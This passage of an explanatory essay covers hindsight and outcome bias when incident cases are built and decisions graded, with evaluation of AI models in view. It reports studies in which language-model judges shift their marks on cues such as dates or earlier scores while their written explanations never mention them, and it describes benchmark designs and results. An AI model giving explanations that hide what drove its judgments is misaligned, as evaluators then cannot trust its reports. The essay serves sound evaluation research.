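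The format of the answer mattered at least as much. When Flash at its high setting gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its shift after an ignored disclosure went from minus 4.0 points to plus 0.5. In another condition, the models learned that a result had happened and then had to say how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100 percent. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error here by 10.7 points.

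Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore the outcome, whereas these models seem to overcorrect for it. Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the question's wording may also have contributed. A one-line situation also leaves little to reinterpret, while an accident report contains hundreds of details that can look like warnings once the outcome is known. The small effects are encouraging for evaluators who want a model to estimate a probability, but less so for those who want it to draft a case.

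Drafting a case is mostly choosing which facts to include. Neither Malberg and colleagues nor Jhang tested whether knowing the ending changes which facts a model chooses, but the model-written hospital summaries in Zhu and colleagues' audit suggest that it might.

An evaluator could test whether knowing the outcome affects which facts the drafting model selects by repeating Fischhoff's first experiment on it. For Flight 1549, the model would get the record up to 1528:05 in four versions: one ending with a landing on the river, one with a landing at LaGuardia, one with a crash short of the runway, and one with no ending. If the slide/rafts appear mainly in the drafts with the river ending, the ending is influencing the selection. The evaluator would need several drafts for each version, because a model's choice of facts also varies from run to run.

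### Reducing the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias is easy but does not seem to work. Motavalli and Nestel report that knowing about the bias has not been shown to reduce it. The only strategy they name as having consistent support is explaining how events could have gone differently.

In *Eliminating the hindsight bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then estimated the probability they would have given each one beforehand. Others did the same but first wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Fewer of those who gave reasons showed hindsight bias.

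Experts recommend asking people for at most two or three alternative explanations, because struggling to come up with a fourth or fifth can make the alternatives seem far-fetched and the real outcome seem more inevitable.

For the Petrov case, the evaluator could write a paragraph on how the same evidence might have preceded a real attack. In that account, an officer ignored three warnings (the "highest" rating, the run of five launches and the tension over the airliner) and was falsely reassured by the radar operators' report. The evaluator then has two lists of relevant facts and can include both. Arkes and colleagues tested the effect on probability estimates, so the idea that the exercise also improves the choice of facts is only a reasonable guess.

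Another remedy is to record people's judgments before they learn the ending. Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing a simulation for discussion before its outcome is clear. A case builder can similarly give colleagues the record up to the decision point and ask them to write down how likely each ending is, what they would do and how hard the choice seems. Written answers also can't drift as the Nixon forecasts did. The colleagues should also list the facts they consider important, because the doctors in the focus groups kept their plans after learning the outcome but changed their minds about which passages mattered.

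It also helps to do this before anyone watches a recording. Replaying events on video can increase hindsight bias, probably because the smooth sequence makes it easy to connect the early signs to the result. Evaluators who build cases from dashboard camera footage or animated flight reconstructions should be especially careful.

The most thorough option is to have people who don't know the ending build the case. One person cuts the record at the decision point, and others choose the facts, write the options and rate the difficulty. The person who makes the cut still knows what happened, so a fixed rule for where to cut is better than that person's sense of when events turned. The builders will also guess that something went wrong, because most files are created for that reason. Mixing in matched cases where nothing went wrong makes this guess less reliable.

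Experience with similar incidents can cause hindsight bias even when the builder of a case doesn't know how its incident ended. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* is a replication of work by Groß and colleagues (2023), who asked people to estimate values and later to recall their estimates. The recalled estimates moved towards the true values even when people had learned only the values of other items in the same domain. Their estimates for new items also improved. A builder who has read fifty reports on icing accidents will therefore be better at judging the fifty-first, but may forget how little the same signs would mean to a crew that hasn't read those reports. Hiring novices would avoid this problem, but they would judge everything else less well.

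Builders who don't know the outcome will also disagree with one another. In the Dutch study, roughly 64 doctors rated each case without an ending. Their estimates of the chance of a bad outcome varied so much that a panel of five would get the average right only to within about 14 points either way for abdominal pain and 27 for chest pain. Bad endings shifted the estimates by 18 and 13 points respectively, so a panel of five could avoid hindsight bias and still be just as far off.

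## Outcome bias in grading decisions

Keeping hindsight out of a case doesn't help much if the grader knows how the event ended. *Outcome bias* is rating a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. Unlike hindsight bias, which changes a grader's view of what the decision-maker should have expected, outcome bias can change the mark even when the grader's estimate of the risk stays the same.

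One of Baron and Hershey's cases shows the difference. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 2 percent of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead with the operation and the man dies. If patients who survive the operation live to 70 on average, operating gives him an expected 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 more years, compared with 10 without it. Even ignoring the pain relief, operating is the better choice as long as the risk of death is below one in three.

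A grader who reads about the death and still puts the risk at 2 percent, but calls the decision bad, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. A grader shows only hindsight bias if they decide that the danger must have been obvious and put the risk at 20 percent, but still call the decision correct because 20 percent is well below the break-even risk of one in three. If the break-even risk had been 10 percent, the same inflated estimate would have changed the grade as well, so hindsight bias is one cause of outcome bias.

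### How far the ending moves a mark

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments in which students read about medical decisions and gambles and how they turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good, even though those who were asked said that results shouldn't count.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the heart case with 2,058 American adults. Participants rated the physician's decision from −3 (very bad) to +3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 among those told that the operation had succeeded and 0.88 among those told that the patient had died. When the same people answered again about a month later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

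The stated risk was also different, at 8 percent for the operation that succeeded and 2 percent for the one that failed. People therefore gave the safer decision the lower mark, so the gap of 0.78 probably understates the bias. They still approved of the decision that ended badly, but less strongly. Its mark of 0.88 is close to the point on the scale labelled "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable".

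Professionals also show outcome bias when judging work in their own specialty. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings judging the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. Every case involved harm, so a grader who sees only accidents can still show outcome bias by judging the worse ones more harshly.

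Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025) that a case's outcome can determine whether a trainee passes. In Rotterdam, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners marked six invented cases, three with a good outcome and three with a bad one. In one case, a trainee took a patient's shortness of breath for pneumonia, prescribed antibiotics and never considered a blood clot in the lung. The trainee's oversight was the same in both versions of the case, but the patient recovered in one and got worse because of an undiagnosed clot in the other. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, and the Dutch pass mark is 6.

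The supervisors' written comments showed little sign of this bias. About 97 percent of them concerned how the trainee had worked, and hardly any mentioned the result. After a bad ending, the supervisors wrote as much praise as before but 31 percent more criticism. They marked each trainee again after writing the comments, and the gap was the same, so having to explain a mark doesn't seem to correct the bias.

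Lea and colleagues' survey on hospital incidents helps to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. Participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm, 3.16 after severe harm and 3.25 after a death. Their ratings of how avoidable the incident was hardly changed, at 4.02, 3.98 and 3.98. They held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse but didn't judge the incident more avoidable, which looks like outcome bias without added hindsight bias. However, every version described something going wrong, so hindsight may already have raised the avoidability ratings in all three.

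Only 41 of the 212 participants were experts in patient safety or investigation. Lea and colleagues report weaker effects among the experts, but the outcome still influenced their judgments. Ten of the 41 recommended some punishment after a death, and six did after little or no harm. That is a rise of about ten percentage points, compared with nine among the public.

### When a bad result is evidence

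Courts have mostly worried about keeping outcomes from swaying jurors. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin objects that a bad outcome can be a legitimate sign of a bad decision. This is correct, and Bayes' rule shows how strong a sign it is.

Suppose that 80 percent of decisions in some field are good, and that bad results follow 10 percent of the good decisions and 30 percent of the poor ones. Out of 100 decisions, 80 are good and 8 of those end badly. The other 20 are poor and 6 of those end badly. Eight of the 14 bad results therefore came from good decisions:

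P(good | bad result) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.14 ≈ 0.57.

A grader who knows only the result should lower their estimate of the chance that the decision was good from 80 to 57 percent. That is a large drop, but the decision is still more likely to have been good than bad.

The result adds less once the grader has read the information set. The table keeps the 10 and 30 percent figures fixed and varies how sure the grader was before learning the result.

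| Chance the decision was good, before the result | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 84% |
| 95% | 86% | 96% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A bad outcome gives a grader who has read the whole file and is 99 percent sure of their judgment reason to move by two points, or not at all if they are certain. A large drop in the mark is then hard to defend as an inference from the outcome. Readers of the heart case had been told the risk, the benefit and the decision. Someone could argue that the death suggested a careless surgeon or a patient frailer than average, but they were asked only whether the physician should have gone ahead.

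Most incidents don't come with a stated risk, so the outcome can be some evidence of what the risk was, but a single outcome changes the estimate a lot only when the grader knew little beforehand. Suppose a grader thinks the chance of a clot, given the breathless patient's symptoms, was either 2 or 20 percent, and finds both figures equally plausible. The average is 11 percent. If the patient turns out to have a clot, 20 percent becomes ten times as likely as 2 percent to be the right figure, and the average rises to about 18 percent. But if the grader has records of 1,000 similar patients, of whom 20 had a clot, one more makes 21 in 1,001 and the estimate stays at about 2 percent.

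Even then, the new estimate should affect the mark only if the decision-maker could have known better. If any competent doctor would have put the risk near 20 percent, the grader has learned from the clot what the trainee should have known, and the trainee deserves a lower mark. If nobody knew the risk at the time, the grader shouldn't use the new estimate, because it became available only after the decision. In both cases, looking up the rate among many similar patients is a better way to estimate the risk than relying on one patient's outcome.

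The objection is even weaker when an AI model gives the answer. A court may suspect that a doctor noticed something that isn't in the notes, such as the patient's colour, and a bad result can support that suspicion. But an evaluator knows exactly what information the model was given. The recorded result also followed someone else's decision, so if a model confirms the attack in the Petrov case, the record doesn't show what would have followed from that answer.

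### Model graders

Language models now do much of the grading, and the few direct tests of outcome bias in them have produced conflicting results. *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 rated an emergency treatment inappropriate 85 percent of the time when the patient later died and never when the patient recovered. This is better called outcome bias than hindsight bias, the paper's term, because GPT-4 was rating the treatment.

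The swing from 0 to 85 percent is far larger than any in the human studies, but it comes from one pair of texts. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes how researchers told the model to answer as 500 different clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, gender and location. These characteristics made little difference, so the 500 answers are closer to repeated answers from one grader than to answers from a panel. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro, whose biases followed a different pattern and sometimes ran in the opposite direction to people's. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

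Toubia and colleagues found no outcome bias in GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They gave it each participant's answers to hundreds of other questions and asked it to respond to the heart case as that person would. These "digital twins" all called the physician's decision correct, with no significant difference between the two endings, although the participants themselves had shown a clear difference.

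This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The failed operation was also the safer one, so a model that marked it up for the lower risk and down for the death could have rated the two operations the same. The twins also seem to have trusted medicine more than their originals did, and a grader that approves of nearly everything doctors do will approve whether or not the patient lives. On another question, about a vaccine that could itself kill, about 45 percent of the people refused the vaccine but only 4 percent of the twins did.

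All these models are old now. The current models that Jhang tested did not inflate their probability estimates after learning a result, which is encouraging. But as the first grader of the heart operation shows, a grader can keep the same estimate and still change the mark.

### Cues that graders follow without mentioning

Research on other irrelevant cues suggests that reading a model grader's explanations is a poor way to look for outcome bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked models to choose the better of two answers and added a line stating when each had supposedly been written. On 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. Its explanations discussed qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never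 mentioned the dates.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, covering six models. On factual questions, four of them never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57 percent of its explanations, yet its choices still shifted by 32 points when the labels were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates when it judged creative writing, but its choices shifted by 71 points. So a model's explanations, whether or not they mention a cue, don't show how much the cue affected its choices. The Rotterdam supervisors' process comments had the same weakness.

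The ending of an incident looks more relevant than an invented date, so a grader may find it harder to set aside. Records also contain other people's verdicts, such as an inquiry's finding of fault or Petrov's reprimand, and these may influence a grader in the same way as an earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an earlier score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* by having eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark of 4.

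Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was close to zero for code review and much larger for summaries, factual answers and creative writing. Judging a decision made under uncertainty is probably more like those three tasks than like code review, since code can often be checked against what it is supposed to do.

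### A grader that remembers the ending

An evaluator can usually hide the ending from human graders by deleting it. Some graders may recognise a famous incident, but the evaluator can ask them afterwards and replace those who did. A language model's training data probably includes the fact that no missiles came in the Petrov case, so the outcome can bias the model's mark even when the evaluator has removed every trace of it from the page.

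An answer can also reveal to the grader how the incident ended. For example, the tested model might write that the situation resembles the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The evaluator has to remove such remarks before grading or set those answers aside.

Outcome bias is worse when the tested model and the grader have both memorised how the incident ended. The tested model uses that memory to choose "malfunction", the grader uses it to approve the choice, and the evaluator records good judgment. Using a grader from another company doesn't solve this, because both companies' models were probably trained on the same news coverage. Evaluators can test for memorised outcomes, but no test justifies assuming that a model has no memory of a famous event. For well-known incidents, human experts who don't recognise the disguised case are safer graders.

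### Blinding, rubrics and swapped endings

Warnings seem to do as little against outcome bias as against hindsight bias. Van Sassen and colleagues note that such warnings have proved ineffective with human reviewers. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, added a sentence asking an OpenAI model to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50 percent longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but its overall bias fell by only 6.9 percent. Kapetanovic and colleagues told a model to disregard the earlier score or asked it to reason step by step, but neither instruction reduced the earlier score's effect on the model's own scores.

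Hiding the ending from the grader works better. In *blinded grading*, the grader sees the information set, the answer and the scoring instructions, and the evaluator checks all three for hints of the ending. Van Sassen and colleagues think that hiding the outcome is neither feasible nor desirable in everyday medical training, where supervisors know their patients and bad results prompt useful criticism. They suggest separating the score from the written comments. An evaluator can go further by locking in a blinded score before revealing the ending to anyone who wants to discuss what the model missed.

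A rubric, which lists what earns marks, should be finished before anyone sees an answer. For the Petrov case, it might award marks for giving a probability that the attack is real, for weighing the radar operators' report against the "highest" rating, and for comparing the harm of the two possible mistakes. "Recognises that the alarm is false" doesn't belong on the list, because it rewards the model for matching the ending. Like the case itself, the rubric should come from someone who doesn't know the ending. (What the rubric should treat as the right decision is a separate problem.)

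A rubric alone isn't enough to prevent bias. Kapetanovic and colleagues' models all had one, and the earlier score still affected their marks. Broad items such as "shows sound judgment" leave the most room for bias, while a specific item such as "gives a probability" leaves almost none.

Evaluators can measure whatever bias is left by having graders mark the same decision with different endings. They take an answer that reports a malfunction, add a sentence stating that no missiles arrived, and have it graded. They then replace that sentence with one stating that five missiles struck, and have it graded again. If *s*<sub>good</sub> and *s*<sub>bad</sub> are the marks for the same answer, the bias over *n* answers is

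*b* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*s*<sub>good</sub> − *s*<sub>bad</sub>).

The equivalent figure for the Rotterdam supervisors is 1.01 marks out of 10. A human grader should see only one version of each answer, as those supervisors did, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. A model can grade both versions in separate conversations that share no memory.

A version without an ending is also useful because it shows how much each ending changes the mark. Suppose a grader gives an answer 8 without an ending, 8.5 with the good one and 5 with the bad one. The bad ending lowers the mark by 3 points, while the good one raises it by only half a point. Averaging the two marks given with endings would produce 6.75, well below the 8 given without one. The evaluator can also ask the grader each time how likely the bad result was on the evidence. If the estimate and the mark both shift toward the ending,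 hindsight bias may explain part of the gap. If only the mark shifts, the grader is showing outcome bias, like the one who blamed the physician while still putting the risk at 2 percent.

Swapping the endings works badly for famous incidents, since a model that remembers the 1983 false alarm may treat a version with five real missiles as fiction. The evaluator can instead test the grader on obscure or invented cases of the same kind. The test should include many cases, because grading one case a thousand times mostly shows how the grader treats that case. Kapetanovic and colleagues had 185,271 usable scores but based their margins of error on the 20 texts.

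Outcome bias matters even to an evaluator who only wants to rank models, because it affects their scores unequally when the models choose differently. In a collection of accidents, a biased grader marks down answers that repeat the original decision and is likely to favour those that depart from it. This gives an advantage to a model that always stops, even when the written key is fair. If two models' scores differ by less than *b*, the evaluator should have the answers graded again by someone who doesn't know how the incidents ended.

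## What counts as the right decision

A grader who doesn't know how the incident ended still needs a standard for a good answer. An evaluator could count a decision as right because it worked, the inquiry recommended it, the rules required it, competent peers would have made it with the same information, or it had the best expected result. These standards agree in easy cases, but in hard cases the same answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

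### Matching history: the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead of bombing the sites. Within two weeks Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. An evaluator might conclude that "blockade" is the correct answer.

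The blockade may have been a lucky bet, though. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. Nobody knows what an air strike would have led to, and one of the best reasons to expect a disaster is that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. American officials confirmed this only decades later, so the answer key can't depend on it.

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) tested how closely a language model would follow the real events. Agents playing the two sides took turns proposing one to three moves each, to a depth of at most four moves. Another agent then gave every ending a value for each side. A program worked backwards from the endings to find the path two players would follow if each always chose its own best move.

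They did this 60 times and compared the paths with a four-step summary of the crisis. GPT-5 labelled every real and simulated step as escalating, signalling, de-escalating or waiting. The counts below are calculated from the match rates in the paper.

| Step in the real crisis | Label | Runs that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Limited pressure with a public warning | Escalate | 32 of 60 |
| Public objections, private willingness to negotiate | Signal | 24 of 60 |
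| Exchange of assurances | De-escalate | 26 of 60 |
| Withdrawal of the missiles | De-escalate | 43 of 43 |

Seventeen runs stopped after three steps, so only 43 had a fourth. When each path was judged as a whole, 56 of the 60 counted as de-escalation, and Jansen and Pehlke conclude that the system reproduces the outcome and the pattern of reasoning behind it. The outcome matches well, but the pattern doesn't, because at most 20 of the 60 runs can have matched the real sequence at every step, even if the matches overlapped as much as possible. Picking among the four labels at random would match about 15 of 60 at each step.

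Agreement with such a famous ending is weak evidence of good judgment. The model has almost certainly read that the crisis ended peacefully. A model that steers every crisis towards peace would also get 56 out of 60, whether or not it understood this one. Running the same procedure on an obscure crisis that ended in war would help distinguish these explanations.

*From Script to Stage* (2025), whose opening instruction was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis," also scores simulated leaders on whether their actions and the final outcome match those of 1962. This is a reasonable way to test a simulator of history, but as a test of judgment it would penalise a model for finding a better move than Kennedy's.

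Judging models by whether they match what people chose has problems even when nobody remembers the event. Jansen and Pehlke also gave models 102 investment proposals that had gone to a vote in a decentralised autonomous organisation, an online group whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. The small open model OSS-20b agreed with the voters on 75 proposals, while the much stronger GPT-5 agreed on only 53. Approving every proposal would have matched the voters on 70. Either GPT-5 was too cautious or the voters approved some bad investments, and we can't tell which from the votes.

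Jansen and Pehlke then gave ten times as much weight to approving a proposal the voters had rejected as to the opposite mistake. GPT-5 did best on this measure, with a penalty of 76, and OSS-20b did worst, with 270. But rejecting all 102 proposals would have brought a penalty of only 70, so a fixed answer beats every model, as with the manager who always stops. The voters' choices also still define what counts as a mistake.

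### What the inquiry recommended

Investigators usually know far more about an incident than an evaluator does, but they write their recommendations for future crews, so what they recommend may not have been possible during the incident. The pilots of Flight 1549 used a checklist meant for engines failing at cruising altitude and had time for only part of it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write one for low altitude. That is good advice, but using a low-altitude checklist can't be the right answer at 1528:05, because it didn't exist yet.

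An inquiry's findings can come closer to judging the decision, as when the NTSB found that ditching gave the best chance of survival. The evaluator still has to check whether the finding depends on evidence from after the event, such as the simulator trials. Inquiries are more useful for establishing what the rules were, what training people had and how often similar equipment had failed.

### What the rules required

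Rules exist before the decision, unlike recommendations. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses Minnesota's list of 29 kinds of medical event that hospitals must report to the state. The model reads an account of an event and decides whether it is reportable, not reportable or uncertain. "Uncertain" is correct when all the facts are known but the law does not cover the case or contradicts itself.

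The answers come from *clause cards*. Each card covers one situation under the law and lists the conditions that settle the verdict, the facts that establish those conditions, and the passages that justify it. A language model drafted the cards and people audited them. Another model then filled in each card with invented facts and turned it into a story with the setting and style of a real Japanese incident report. Automated checks rejected stories that no longer met the card's conditions. The right answer is therefore set before the story is written.

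Two patient-safety experts agreed with the verdict on 28 of 30 sampled cases with complete facts, and agreed that the law was unclear in all 30 uncertain cases they read. The models did much worse on the uncertain cases.

| Model | Complete facts (3,455 cases) | Missing facts (1,362) | Uncertain law (257) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% |
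| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% |

In the cases with missing facts, the model could request them before deciding. GPT-5 classified 72 percent of the uncertain cases as reportable. Newer models have since replaced all four. The 257 uncertain cases come from only 11 clause cards, so the last column mostly shows how the models handled 11 gaps in one state's law. Still, a test with only complete cases would have rated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as practically equal.

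This kind of answer key can also be used to check a model's reasons. GPT-5.5 got 94.6 percent of all verdicts right but scored only 74.3 out of 100 for citing the right legal passages, on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary citations.

Rules work well as an answer key when the question is about the rule itself, such as whether an event is reportable. They don't settle whether a surgeon made a good decision. They also fit badly when their writers didn't foresee the situation. Petrov's instructions were to go by the computer readouts, so an answer key based on them would mark his choice wrong. American aviation law lets a captain depart from any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, so an evaluator of Flight 1549 needs another standard.

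### What competent peers would have done

Safety investigators often use the *substitution test*, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s. They imagine replacing the person involved with someone of similar training and experience who knows only what that person knew. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the individual makes little sense.

The test is about blame, however, and a whole profession can share a bad habit. NASA had kept flying shuttles for years despite O-ring damage before *Challenger*, and another manager from the same programme might well have approved the launch too. That would be a reason not to single out one manager, but it wouldn't make launching the right decision.

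An evaluator can run the test with actual peers by giving them the information set and recording what they choose. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) made a similar comparison, giving six models the same reading material and options as students who took part in geopolitical simulations, including one about Greenland. A match with the students shows only that a model decides like a student, so an evaluator has to recruit diplomats to learn whether it decides like a competent diplomat.

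Competent people also disagree. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 81 contested questions about early breast cancer. Between 61 and 69 specialists had voted on each question at a 2025 conference. The models picked the specialists' most popular answer 54 to 64 percent of the time. On questions with at least three options, they picked one of the two most popular answers 77 to 89 percent of the time.

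Across all the questions, the models agreed with the most popular answer 58.6 percent of the time, while random choices would have agreed 29.8 percent of the time. On questions with only two options, the figures were 65 and 50 percent, a difference that could be chance. Counting either of the top two answers as a match makes guessing easier, since a random choice among three options succeeds two times in three.

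To compare how united the specialists were on different questions, Oseledchyk and colleagues calculated

consensus strength = 100 × (*P*<sub>max</sub> − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *P*<sub>max</sub> is the share of votes for the most popular answer and *k* is the number of options. If 60 percent of the specialists agree, the consensus strength is 20 when there are two options and 50 when there are five. Every extra 20 points roughly doubled the odds that a model would agree with the majority.

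If only the majority answer counts as correct, models therefore lose most marks on questions where the experts were split. On 40 of the 81 questions, at most two of the four models matched the majority. Oseledchyk, an oncologist and the only reviewer of these 40, attributed 18 to gaps in the models' knowledge or reasoning, 14 to a defensible alternative and eight to a useful insight. If that is right, 22 of the 40 disagreements were not errors, though a second reviewer might have sorted them differently.

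### Scoring against a divided panel

When experts disagree, graders can give partial credit. Medical schools do this in *script concordance tests*, where a student reads a short case, learns one new fact and says how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment. The usual score for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If ten experts split six, three and one, the answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents a benchmark that tests language models on 750 such questions. Partial credit reflects disagreement, but the second answer would still earn 0.5 if the three experts chose it because they had all misread the same scan.

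Another method is to have experts rate each possible action separately, so that several can be right. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, altering the details to protect patients. The cases included 4,249 possible actions in total. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm.

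- **7 to 9:** the doctor should do it, and leaving it out is an error.
- **4 to 6:** uncertain, so neither doing it nor leaving it out counts as a harmful error.
- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not do it.

The three raters could mark two actions as equivalent, such as two suitable antibiotics. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed; otherwise it dropped one level.

This approach suits incidents better than a single correct multiple-choice answer, because real decisions often involve several actions at once. It also captures harm from inaction. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of the cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for the models' advice. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the models' severe errors, but some may not be real omissions, because the automated grader often failed to credit an action that an answer only implied.

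The three physicians' ratings were within two points of each other on 95.5 percent of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate. That figure leaves out the actions rated uncertain, where an evaluator would expect the most disagreement.

### What had the best expected result

The experts in that study estimated expected results by judgment. An evaluator who can find the probabilities and losses can calculate the expected results instead, as in the rule for stopping. The expected result is the only one of the five standards that explains why a decision was right. By that standard, the right option may be one that failed, broke a rule or would have surprised every colleague.

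Scoring decisions requires numbers that people may dispute. To combine errors into one score, Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because they kept the models' rankings stable, which is sensible for a leaderboard but doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. They also told the physicians to ignore cost and the burden on the health system, so an expensive scan that rarely helps anyone may be rated merely "uncertain".

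When people disagree about the numbers, the evaluator can try a range of them. For *Challenger*, delay is the better choice under any plausible weighting of the crew's lives against a wait for warmer weather, so the case can have a single right answer. In the Dutch abdominal-pain case, a panel of five doctors could have put the risk on either side of the level that would justify a scan, so scanning and waiting are both defensible and the answer key should accept either.

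### Grading open-ended answers

A written answer may contain a good idea that isn't in any answer key. HypoArena, the benchmark in which models propose explanations for an accident or other puzzle, therefore compares answers with each other. According to *Before the Action*, a judge model reads the case and two sets of hypotheses, then rates one set as better or much better than the other, or the two as about equal. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and the benchmark averages the two verdicts.

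A statistical model turns the results into ratings. In its basic form, each competitor has a strength *s*, and

P(A beats B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>).

HypoArena uses an extended version that allows ties. The same judge also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, on criteria such as grounding in the facts, insight and breadth. These scores bunched near the top. In the scientific fields, at least 95 percent were 4 or higher, and the averages of the best and worst entries were less than a point apart. The pairwise ratings spread over more than 360 points, but the two scales use different units, so the wider spread doesn't by itself mean the pairwise method is more accurate.

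Agreement with human experts is better evidence. Experts made 1,500 of the same comparisons, and their overall ranking matched the judge model's with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, meaning about 95 percent of pairs of competitors were in the same order. Tau was 0.97 for financial analysis, 0.85 for social science and 0.53 for biomedical science. The experts judged no accident cases. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 66 percent of individual comparisons, though the two produced similar rankings. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of the quality of an answer to one incident.

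The competitors included a reference answer that GPT-5.4 had written from the completed report. Its position depended heavily on the method.

| Grading method | All cases | Accident cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, first judge | 4th of 16 | 2nd |
| Pairwise, second judge | 7th | 4th |
| Scores from 1 to 5, first judge | 1st | 1st |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all beat the reference overall when scored by the first judge. This doesn't mean that they investigated better than the NTSB, since the reference doesn't simply restate the official cause. The judge was also given only the reconstructed case, and none of its six criteria measures whether a hypothesis is true, so a broad, well-argued list of hypotheses can score higher than a narrower one that includes the real cause.

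Another drawback of pairwise grading for decisions is that the better of two answers may still be dangerous. An evaluator can have experts list actions that no competent person would take, fail any answer that includes one, and compare only the rest.

### Describing choices without grading them

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark has no correct answers. Jensen and colleagues say they didn't use experts as a baseline because experts can disagree so starkly that the study would have needed many of them, from a wide range of backgrounds. They report the models' tendencies instead. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in anywhere from 8 percent of answers (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Both of those models are Chinese.

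A higher rate isn't necessarily worse. Across the eight models, the rate averaged 31 percent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 percent when it was advising the United States, but countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a verdict on any model or a ranking of the models' fitness to advise on nuclear matters.

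Some faults can be detected without knowing the right decision. On 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser that recommends both on identical information is unreliable, whichever is right.

The researchers also checked whether their answer options left out a better one. They added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, and the models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating under conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or not. An answer key limited to those two options would have forced the models to choose one they had otherwise rejected.

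### Choosing a standard for each incident

| Incident | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule covers the situation | What the rule required | Whether a hospital must report an event |
| Good data on risks, and losses people can compare | Best expected result | Launching with cold O-rings |
| Skilled work with little data | Ratings from a panel of peers | A patient with an unclear illness |
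| A unique crisis where experts disagree about the likely response | No single answer | Cuba in 1962 |

The table omits what worked at the time and what the inquiry recommended because neither is a sound answer key by itself. Both can still help the evaluator estimate risks or find options that a panel should consider.

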